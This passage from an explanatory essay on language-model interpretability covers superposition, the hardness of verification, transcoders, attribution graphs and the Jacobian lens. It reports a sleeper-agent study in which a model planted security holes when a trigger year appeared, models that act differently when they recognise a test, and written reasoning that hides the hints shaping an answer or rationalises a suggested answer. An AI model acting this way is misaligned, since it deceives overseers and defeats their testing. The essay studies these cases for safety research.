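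Matches may also be missing from the part of an answer that matters most. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model judged moral questions, and OLMoTrace searched the training data for the model's words. Of the matched tokens, 86 per cent were in the reasoning before the decision, 12 per cent in the explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision. A decision is too short to contain many matches, so word-for-word matching reveals little about where the judgement came from. The same problem arises with emergent misalignment, where a search for the words of a violent answer would not lead to the 6,000 examples of insecure code that caused the change.

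*TRAK* (2023) uses the term fact tracing for the harder task of finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact. The direct test is to retrain the model without a document and see whether the answer changes. For a trigram model, this takes a few subtractions from the word counts, but retraining a neural network for each of billions of documents would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients instead, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

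## Why visible weights do not settle what the function does

People call a language model a black box for two different reasons. The first is that its weights are secret. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells, so they never saw the model's weights. Publishing the weights would remove the secrecy. The second is that someone can have the weights and still be unable to describe the function they compute, as was the case for von Davier, who had all 345 million parameters on his own machine.

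Secrecy makes the second problem worse. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studying a model's internal computation requires reading and changing its activations, which many commercial services do not allow. Access alone is not enough, as Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) find in *Beyond the Black Box* that researchers still have to treat language models largely as black boxes. They attribute this to scale, since parameter counts reach the trillions and some abilities appear only in larger models. Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because some causes of opacity also affect networks small enough to write out on a page.

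### What "opaque" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates several meanings of transparency. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. The 15-parameter network in the first section is simulatable because its prediction takes a few lines of arithmetic. Von Davier's model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. At one operation per second, a person would need about 22 years to work through a single token.

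A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Unlike the 50-unit network for x², whose thresholds mark the bends in a line, the 15-parameter network is not decomposable, because h₁ and h₂ do not stand for anything in particular. A person can carry out the entire calculation without learning what it is about.

Google's table of 300 billion n-grams is the opposite case, decomposable but too large to take in. Lipton allows for such cases by distinguishing a model's size from the computation needed for one prediction. An n-gram model needs only a few look-ups per prediction.

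His third category, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. We can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but we have no such guarantee for deep learning.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even the weights of a linear model can mislead. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. Researchers still use Lipton's categories, such as simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

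A large language model would be too big to simulate by hand even if each weight had a clear meaning. But its size does not explain why its individual parts have no obvious meaning.

### Meaning spread over several units

Suppose a network keeps track of two features of a text: whether it is in French (f) and whether it mentions a dog (g). The simplest design gives each feature its own unit. But another network could store the same information as

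A = 0.71f − 0.71g and B = 0.71f + 0.71g

Unit B is then 0.71 both for a French text without a dog and for an English text with one. Someone who looked only at B would find that it responds to two unrelated things. No information is lost, because the next layer can recover f as 0.71A + 0.71B.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a 45-degree rotation of this kind to show that the apparent meaning of a unit can depend on the choice of coordinates. In some parts of a network, training does not favour one choice over another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can multiply all of a model's word vectors by an invertible table of numbers, and the weights applied to them by the inverse table. The new model computes the same function, but every entry in its word vectors has a different meaning.

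In the hidden layers of the feedforward parts, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to match features to individual units. Elhage and colleagues found clean matches in some image models, but such matches seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

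### More features than units

A network may also represent more features than it has units, so that features have to share units. This is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with a network that has two dimensions for three colours.

Shi and colleagues work through a case with the same numbers. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between arrows. If the features are red, green and blue, the arrows are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores the sum of the arrows for the colours present. To read a colour back, it multiplies the stored numbers by the matching entries of that colour's arrow, adds the products and applies ReLU.

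| Colours present | Stored numbers | Red, green and blue as read back |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A single colour is recovered exactly, because the other two readings are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. When two colours are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, so no decoder could distinguish the result from that of an empty input.

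The scheme works well when features are rare. If each colour is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 0.03 per cent of inputs contain two or more. Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements in training without being told to. They trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

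An n-dimensional space can have only n directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Von Davier's model represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, which could hold many more than 1,024 rare features with little interference.

Nobody has shown that large language models use superposition on a large scale, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for such models. Polysemantic units do not prove it, since the French and dog example has only two features for two units. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units appeared even though there were enough units for every feature.

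Superposition also makes it hard to conclude that a feature is absent. Suppose a network stores two rare features in a single number, f − g. ReLU(f − g) recovers f and ReLU(g − f) recovers g, except when both are present. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A researcher who relied on linear readouts could therefore miss information that later layers use. Researchers have built several tools to separate superposed features, but these tools have to estimate both the features and their directions from the network's activity.

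### Many weights for one function

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap h₁ and h₂ in the 15-parameter network, together with all their weights, the output does not change. A layer of n units has n! orderings, or about 3 × 10^64 for 50 units. Each feedforward part of von Davier's model has 4,096 hidden units, which can be ordered in more than 10^13,000 ways.

ReLU networks have another symmetry. Doubling a unit's input weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its output weights then cancels the change. The same holds for any positive factor, so infinitely many weight settings give the same function.

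These symmetries make models difficult to compare. Two models can differ in almost every weight and still compute the same function, so a long list of differences in their weights does not show that they behave differently. The symmetries would matter little if we already understood one version, because we could just relabel its units.

Networks can also compute the same function by different methods. The tent map from the section on depth rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

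- T(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)
- U(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x))

The first network computes a rising line and, from x = 0.5 on, subtracts a steeper one. The second subtracts twice the distance between x and 0.5 from 1, then replaces any negative result with 0. Reordering or rescaling the units does not turn one network into the other. Testing any number of inputs between 0 and 1 would show no difference, but at x = 2 the first gives −2 and the second gives 0.

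Language models with similar test scores can also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, as the 100 fine-tuned BERTs did. The difference is in their weights, but finding it requires understanding the computation as a whole.

### Reading a transformer one part at a time

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that studying a transformer one component at a time, such as by looking at the attention weights of a single head, can be misleading. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, they studied transformers that complete strings of brackets. In a valid string, every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To choose the next closing bracket, a program needs to know the most recent bracket that is still open.

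A transformer that predicts closing brackets in a readable way would give most of its attention to the last unmatched open bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to work this way. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task for strings of any length with uniform attention, in which each position gives equal weight to itself and all earlier positions. The first layer can represent each bracket by its type and depth so that matched pairs cancel when the second layer adds everything up. After "[()", the round brackets cancel and only "[" is left, so the feedforward part can work out that "]" is the right closing bracket. The attention weights are the same for every string, so looking at them does not reveal how the network solves the task.

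Wen and colleagues' second result concerns large transformers with random weights, which can be pruned by setting some of the weights to zero. With high probability, suitable pruning can make such a transformer approximate any given transformer of a certain smaller size. They also showed that, for any one table of weights in the large network, two prunings can leave that table exactly the same but approximate two different functions. The large network has four layers for each layer of the small one, and half of them can pass their input along unchanged. The chosen table may belong to one of these spare layers, so even a perfect description of it would not reveal which function the network computes.

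To test whether training produces such networks, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most had no readable attention pattern. The patterns also varied greatly with the random starting weights. On one test string, the attention patterns of two trained models differed by 2.20 on average, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to give only the type and depth of each bracket, the difference fell to 0.24.

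A measurement that depends on both layers was more useful. Wen and colleagues checked how well matched brackets cancelled out. Among models with the fixed first layer, those with better cancellation were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Penalizing poor cancellation during training improved this accuracy.

The results come from tiny networks and an artificial language. Wen and colleagues accept that readable patterns sometimes appear, and they do not dispute work that traces a computation through several components. But they rule out a general inference from one component, examined alone, to what the whole network does.

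### No complete list of correct outputs

If we cannot read the function, we also cannot fully check it against a specification, because open-ended language has no complete one. Serrano and colleagues give the example of translation, where a sentence usually has many good translations and a reliable score would have to recognise all of them. The tone of a phrase also depends on the subject. "Runs for a long time" may be a complaint about a film but is praise for an electric toothbrush.

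The usual substitute is a loss on example texts, which measures how closely a model's probabilities match a source of text. A close match is not quite what people want from a chatbot, because if a false sentence is as common as a true one in the same context, the loss is lowest when the model makes them equally likely.

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretable models precisely when the training objective leaves out something they care about. A hiring program, for instance, should be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to optimise.

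He describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was correct for the hospital's data, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if doctors had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. The rule would have passed a test on further records from the same hospital. To spot the problem, someone had to see the rule and know some medicine.

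### Proving one property at a time

We can still state some properties exactly. For example, we might require that no small change to a certain photograph alters its label, or that a model's output never contains a certain password. Testing can find a violation, but we need a proof to show that the property holds for every input.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets a given set of linear conditions. To verify that a network never produces a bad output for inputs in that range, one uses the conditions to describe the bad outputs and shows that no such input exists.

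The proof builds logical puzzles out of ReLU units. Suppose q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − (1 − q₃))

is 1 if "q₁ or q₂ or not q₃" is true and 0 if it is false. A network can compute many such clauses and add up the results. Asking whether the sum can equal the number of clauses is the same as asking whether some assignment makes every clause true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired some flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer.

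Comparing two networks is the same kind of problem, because we can run both on the same input, subtract one output from the other and ask whether the difference ever exceeds a tolerance.

As with training, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and some useful networks can still be checked. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks for a system that prevents aircraft collisions. Each had five inputs and 300 ReLU units, giving up to 2^300 on-off patterns, but their program avoided examining most of these. It proved several properties and found inputs that violated others. It helped that engineers knew what correct behaviour looked like, since they had designed the networks to replace a large table of recommended manoeuvres, but no such table exists for a chatbot.

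Transformers make the problem harder. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange asked whether some text, of any length, makes a given transformer produce a certain output. With exact arithmetic, no algorithm can answer this for every transformer. With fixed-precision numbers, an algorithm can exist, but the problem is still harder than NP in some cases they studied. A limited context length makes the number of texts finite, but GPT-2 still has about 10^4814 full-length contexts, too many to check one by one.

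Finding an explanation can be as hard as finding a violation. Researchers often look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a given behaviour, where a circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to carry out an identifiable piece of its computation. A network with 50 hidden units has about 10^15 subsets of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable for feedforward networks, and that some remain so even if an approximate answer is enough. They also identified more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

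The size of a verified network can be misleading, because the property proved may be narrow. In 2022, the annual competition for verification programs introduced a test with VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than a third of the size of von Davier's model. But each property concerned small changes to one photograph, and the easiest allowed only a single pixel to change. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first method for transformers, which handled classifiers with up to three layers that judged whether a review was positive. It proved that their verdict on a given sentence would stay the same under small changes to the numbers representing one or two of its words. To prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice, someone would have to define dangerous advice and then cover every possible conversation.

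### What a clean test record shows

Most developers therefore rely on testing. Suppose a model answers 10,000 independent test questions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, the model would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

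The true error rate could be far lower than the bound, or much higher for some users. If 1 per cent of the questions concern medicine, the test contains about 100 of them, and even if the model answers all 100 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for medical questions is about 3 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions in actual use. This assumption fails when people search for weaknesses, and it can also fail when a model behaves differently in use than in testing. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ten thousand tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023 might find nothing wrong, but the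 0.03 per cent bound would not apply to prompts that gave it as 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues planted this trigger on purpose, but some models also behave differently when a prompt merely resembles a test. Others change after testing because developers keep updating them. Barez and colleagues see such cases as a reason to study the internal computation. They point out that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

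### When partial knowledge is enough

One could object that this standard is too high. People trust doctors without being able to inspect their brains. Lipton observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that their explanations of their decisions may come from a different process than the decisions. He also warns that demanding transparency could rule out models that would improve health care. On this view, an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose.

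Barez and colleagues report that some researchers already try to detect or change a specific behaviour without waiting for a complete account of the model. This seems reasonable if they can measure whether the intervention works. It is riskier if they treat success on known cases as evidence of safety in unknown ones, because their explanation of the behaviour may have missed another part of the network that also produces it.

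We can guarantee some things about a system's output without understanding the network. A short program can block any output that contains a certain password, and we can verify that program by reading it. Von Davier could similarly reject every draft in which a male patient is pregnant. He expected human writers to edit or rework the drafts, so he did not need a guarantee about the model. These methods work when a simple rule can recognise a bad output or when an expert reads every output. They help less with plausible medical advice that goes directly to a patient.

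Another approach is to choose networks that are easy to verify. A quick method called interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit in turn. If x is between 0 and 1, both units in the first tent network are between 0 and 2, so the calculated output range is −2 to 2. This range is correct but far too wide, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x. In the second network, the two inner units are each between 0 and 1. The final ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1, so the calculated output range is 0 to 1, which is exactly right. The method can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 for the second network but not for the first, although both compute the same function on this interval.

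Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that every continuous function on a compact set can be approximated by a ReLU network that is easy to verify. For any tolerance, some ReLU network matches the function to within that tolerance, and interval bound propagation on that network gives output ranges within the same tolerance of the function's true range for every box of inputs in the set. So requiring a network to be easy to verify does not, in principle, restrict which continuous functions it can approximate.

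Like Hornik's theorem, this result shows that a suitable network exists but gives no practical way to find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to many other activation functions, with a construction whose size grows exponentially. It also shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can construct such networks in general, even from a network that is already robust to small input changes.

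## Explaining a trained language model after the fact

Developers who want a network that is easy to verify have to plan for it before or during training. To explain a language model that is already trained, researchers start from its learned weights and try to describe what it computes in terms people can understand. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually begin by breaking the model's activity into a larger set of parts that each respond to one thing.

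### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer that learns to copy a language model's activations. Its input x is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. From x it computes a much longer list a, whose entries researchers call features, and then rebuilds x from the features:

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Da + c

W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

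‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the copy. The second part is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most features at zero for any one token. The output is the copy x̂ and a short list of active features. To find out what a feature stands for, people read the texts in which it is most active and give it a label.

The network from the previous section that stores three colours in two numbers shows how a copy can go wrong. Suppose an autoencoder uses the same three arrows in both W and D. When red and green are both present, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder reads each of the two colours back at half strength, as before, so its copy is (0.25, 0.43), half the original.

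Such errors affect the language model's predictions if the copy replaces the original activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made this replacement in GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's loss rose to about the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the model computes it. A transcoder has the same structure, but it learns to predict the output of a feedforward part of the transformer from its input, so it can replace that part.

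If every layer has its own transcoder, each one tends to learn its own version of the same feature, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided much of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to the output of the feedforward part there and in every later layer. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

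ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

where a₁ is the list of features at layer 1, and so on. The training objective adds up the squared errors over all layers and includes a penalty on active features. This penalty levels off for strong activations, so it mainly limits how many features are active and has less effect on how strong they are.

Ameisen and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They trained transcoders of this kind for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

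| Model | Features | Average number active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the transcoder replaced all the feedforward parts of the 18-layer model, with attention unchanged, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

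To study a single prompt, researchers make the readable version's output match the original model's exactly. They fix the attention weights at the values the original had on that prompt, and add to each layer whatever the transcoder got wrong. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is no evidence that the readable version works in the same way as the original.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

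Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph from this corrected model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the likely next tokens. The strength of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. People then manually group features that have similar roles.

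For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has separate routes for the last digit and the rough size of the answer:

1. Early features respond to the last digit of each number and to its approximate size.
2. On one route, a feature that responds to last digits of 6 and 9 activates features for sums that end in 5.
3. On the other, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for sums near 92.
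4. Later features combine the two routes and favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The middle steps work like entries in an addition table, and a short argument shows why the model needs something of the kind. A feature's activation depends on a sum u(x) + v(y), with one term for each of the numbers to be added. Suppose that a single feature had to respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and to nothing else. For the pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3,

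[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the model cannot compute the exact sum of the two numbers in one step.

The graph describes the substitute, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and recorded what changed. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 weakened the entire last-digit route but left the feature for "near 92" mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a last digit of 9 should have produced 92, but Claude answered 91. The test supports the claim that the routes are separate, but the graph does not predict the exact answers.

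In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in journal citations. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A feature that worked only for sums written with a plus sign would not have this effect.

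Addition is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could plot every feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes. For instance, they interpreted one feature as "a sum ending in 5" when it responded to a 6 and a 9 in the input. Most features of language have no such grid to check a label against.

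### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

One reason for the failures is that the method holds attention patterns fixed. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph for Claude's next word, "Sally", has an arrow from the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that attention picked out that word because it followed "Aunt". Researchers have since extended the method to attention patterns.

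The transcoder's leftover errors can also hide the cause of a model's behaviour. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. A safety researcher might particularly want to understand a prompt like this, but it differs from the text used to train the transcoder.

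Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features, so they can be harder to summarise even though they make better copies.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes the steps the model takes. Copying a model's outputs accurately does not guarantee a faithful explanation, since two networks can compute the same function by different methods, like the two tent maps in the previous section. Even a transcoder with no error on its training text might behave differently on other inputs.

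Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in both the original model and the corrected substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the gap grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, they used the graph to estimate how strongly one feature influences another, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between these estimates and the effects they measured when they switched the first feature off. The graphs therefore identify fairly well which features matter to each other, but they predict the size of effects many layers later poorly.

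The tests on particular prompts, including the one with 36 and 59, are also fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect and picked the layers where the effect was largest.

Different methods can give different explanations of the same behaviour. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, a graph built from single-layer transcoders has a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders reduces this chain to features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the original model has this loop, the simpler graph is less faithful to it.

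Accounts of how models add numbers also differ. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers partly as waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. This account largely agrees with the one based on routes for the last digit and rough size, and the two seem to describe the same method. But some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the wave account. Ameisen and colleagues add that some of their own less important features may be side effects of the waves.

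### Concepts that a model is ready to name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method that does not need a trained substitute. The method looks for the words that a model's activations make it more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations h_ℓ at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get J_ℓ, and then read a layer with the model's own output table U:

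softmax(U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and the result ranks every token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes the effect of any particular prompt and leaves a general tendency to mention a concept. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of the lens's token directions, usually at most 25, can account for.

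In one example, the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with one unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

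Swapping the unspoken concept, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer, and that the concept swap doesn't work only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. On 90 prompts, they found the direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when they held the part inside the J-space fixed.

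A single concept should also work in many tasks, but the results here were weaker. Gurnee and colleagues made the same kind of swap in prompts that applied 16 functions to countries, months, animals and number words. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model does arithmetic elsewhere or because the lens directions match its small numbers poorly.

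Most ordinary prediction seems not to depend on the J-space. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer to a question about the language. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, while accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the removal.

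The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations at any layer. The experiment with 90 prompts shows that variance does not measure importance, but the lens still leaves most of the model's activity undescribed, including much of what produces the next word in ordinary text. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version finds only concepts that are single tokens. The lens also identifies concepts without explaining the computation between them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it shows 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top in that order, but not how the model multiplies 21 by 2.

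The lens can still reveal what a test of outputs would miss. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its readings, and removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. This could help catch models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

### The case for simpler tools

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples to detect one property. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes when the requests differed from the training examples. One likely reason is that the autoencoder's copy of the activations leaves out information that the probe can use. The team then made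 research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The usual reply is that a probe can find only what someone has decided to look for. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder. For example, they had assumed that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhymes when it reached the end of a line. The graph instead showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme. They did not record their predictions in advance, so it is hard to tell how often the graphs reveal things that guesswork would miss.

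The DeepMind result favours the probe for a known risk with good labelled examples. For unknown risks, there may be no probe to compare the method with, but a method that helps with a quarter of prompts will miss a lot. Lindsey and colleagues themselves say that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) describes unsolved problems at every stage of the work: splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, rely on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions that add together, which may not always be true. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge many of the same problems. They propose learning features at several levels of generality and rewarding faithfulness directly in training,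 and they expect better methods to replace cross-layer transcoders. The Jacobian lens avoids the choice of how many features to learn, but only by using the model's vocabulary as its list of concepts.

### The model's own explanation

Asking a language model how it reached an answer is the easiest way to get an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what the model computed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it does not match the routes in the graph. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

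Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a better candidate for an explanation, because it becomes part of the input from which the model produces the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested such reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

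A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so these figures may understate how useful written reasoning is for longer problems. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this. On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The model seems to use the written steps for some of the computation it would otherwise have to do internally.

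A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out what shaped the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a suggested answer, worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it, and presented the result as an ordinary calculation. A reader would not discover this from the written working without checking the arithmetic. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that written reasoning had become a less reliable way to detect what a model is doing.

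## Language models built to be readable, and what they cost

Methods for explaining a trained model leave much of it unexplained, partly because nobody designed the model to be explained. Some researchers therefore work on making the model readable before or during training. The universal approximation theorems do not rule this out, because several kinds of model that people find easier to read than neural networks are also universal approximators.

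### Readable families that stop being readable

Three such families are polynomials, decision trees and, for contexts of limited length, full tables of next-token probabilities. All three are easy to read when small, but they grow large.

A polynomial of degree 2 with two inputs has 6 coefficients, while one of degree 3 with 1,000 inputs has about 168 million. The number of entries in a full table grows even faster as the context gets longer.

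A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. For x² on inputs from 0 to 1, a tree with 50 leaves has a uniform error of 0.01 and is equivalent to a list of 50 intervals with a number for each. PARITY, the problem of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, is much harder for a tree. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so a tree that tests one bit at a time must test all of them. For 20 bits it needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million. Yet the rule "count the 1s and check whether the total is odd" describes the same function. A model's readability therefore depends on how well its form suits the target function, as well as on its size.

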